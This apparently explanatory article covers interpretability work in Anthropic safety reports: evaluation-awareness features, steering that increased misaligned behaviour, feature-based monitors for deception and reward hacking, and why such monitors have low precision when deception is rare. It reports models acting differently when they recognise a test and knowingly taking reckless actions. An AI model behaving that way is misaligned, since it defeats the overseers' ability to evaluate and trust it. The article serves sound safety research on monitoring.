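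Anthropic has studied features related to evaluation awareness, or signs that a model recognises a test. This matters because a model might behave better when it appears to be under test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published in 2025, was the company's first safety report of this kind to include mechanistic interpretability tools. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that features related to evaluations became active more often later in training, and that the researchers then steered the model with them. According to Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing the features made the model mention tests much less and in some cases increased misaligned behaviour. Even then, the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

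Here too, training-related changes in activation suggested which features to examine, and an intervention provided the evidence about behaviour. The intervention matters because a model can represent information that makes little difference to what it does. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

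Some statements in these reports concern only what a model represents. For example, Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicate Claude Mythos 5 is aware that certain reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. This would be useful to know even if the representation had no effect on the actions, but it does not show that strengthening the representation would stop them.

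The same features can also serve as monitors. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company used gradient attribution to identify causally important features. *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that checked samples of training transcripts using features for deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and evaluation awareness. A feature can be useful for monitoring without influencing behaviour, as long as it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

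### Monitoring for rare behaviour

Suppose that 1 transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of the deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, is

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.99}{2} = 0.945$$

For a monitor that only flags or doesn't flag, this is also its AUC. Among a million transcripts, 100 are deceptive and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Its precision is therefore

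$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} = 0.0089$$

so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. Ordinary accuracy, about 99 per cent here, would hide the problem as well. IoU, calculated on all million transcripts, would reveal it, with a value of only 0.009.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of transcripts is deceptive, and the monitor flags a fraction $t$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the rest,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

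The same monitor looks very different at different base rates.

| Share of transcripts that are deceptive | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 95.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as in the first row. This balance matters less for hallucination, which is common in many settings, than for deception, which may be rare. If 1 in 10,000 transcripts were deceptive, this monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009 per cent for half its alarms to be real. Even with no false alarms, a developer would need about 33,000 honest transcripts to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no higher.

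A monitor with low precision can still be useful as a first filter. This one reduces a million transcripts to about 10,000 and keeps 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would raise precision to about 45 per cent and still catch 81 of the 100. Two features from the same autoencoder, or two scores computed from the same activations, are unlikely to have independent errors.

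The relevant scores for monitoring are precision and the share of cases caught, measured on data with the real base rate and mix of subjects. A representative sample may contain too few positives to measure the share caught, so developers can estimate $t$ and $f$ separately and combine them with the formula. Both $t$ and $f$ can change in a new setting, as the drop in AUC between subjects in the hallucination study suggests.

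### Changing behaviour and explaining it

A claim that editing certain components will make a model safer needs to be tested by intervention, because recorded activations don't in general determine what an intervention will do. The test should apply the edit the developer plans to use, at the same strength and on the same number of components. Attribution can help choose the components, but its estimates became much less accurate when Guo and colleagues steered further. The refusal edits show why the test should also edit matched random components for comparison and measure unrelated abilities.

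Calling a set of components "the mechanism" of a behaviour is a stronger claim, because it implies that the behaviour depends on them. Steering with a feature can show that the feature can produce misaligned answers, but the model may normally produce them in another way. To test whether components are necessary, researchers have to disable them on inputs where the behaviour occurs naturally, and check that the behaviour stops while other abilities remain. They also have to test groups, because removing components one at a time can miss a pair like R and S, each of which compensates when the other is removed. If several different groups turn out to be sufficient, it is more accurate to name the groups tested and describe each as one way to produce the behaviour.
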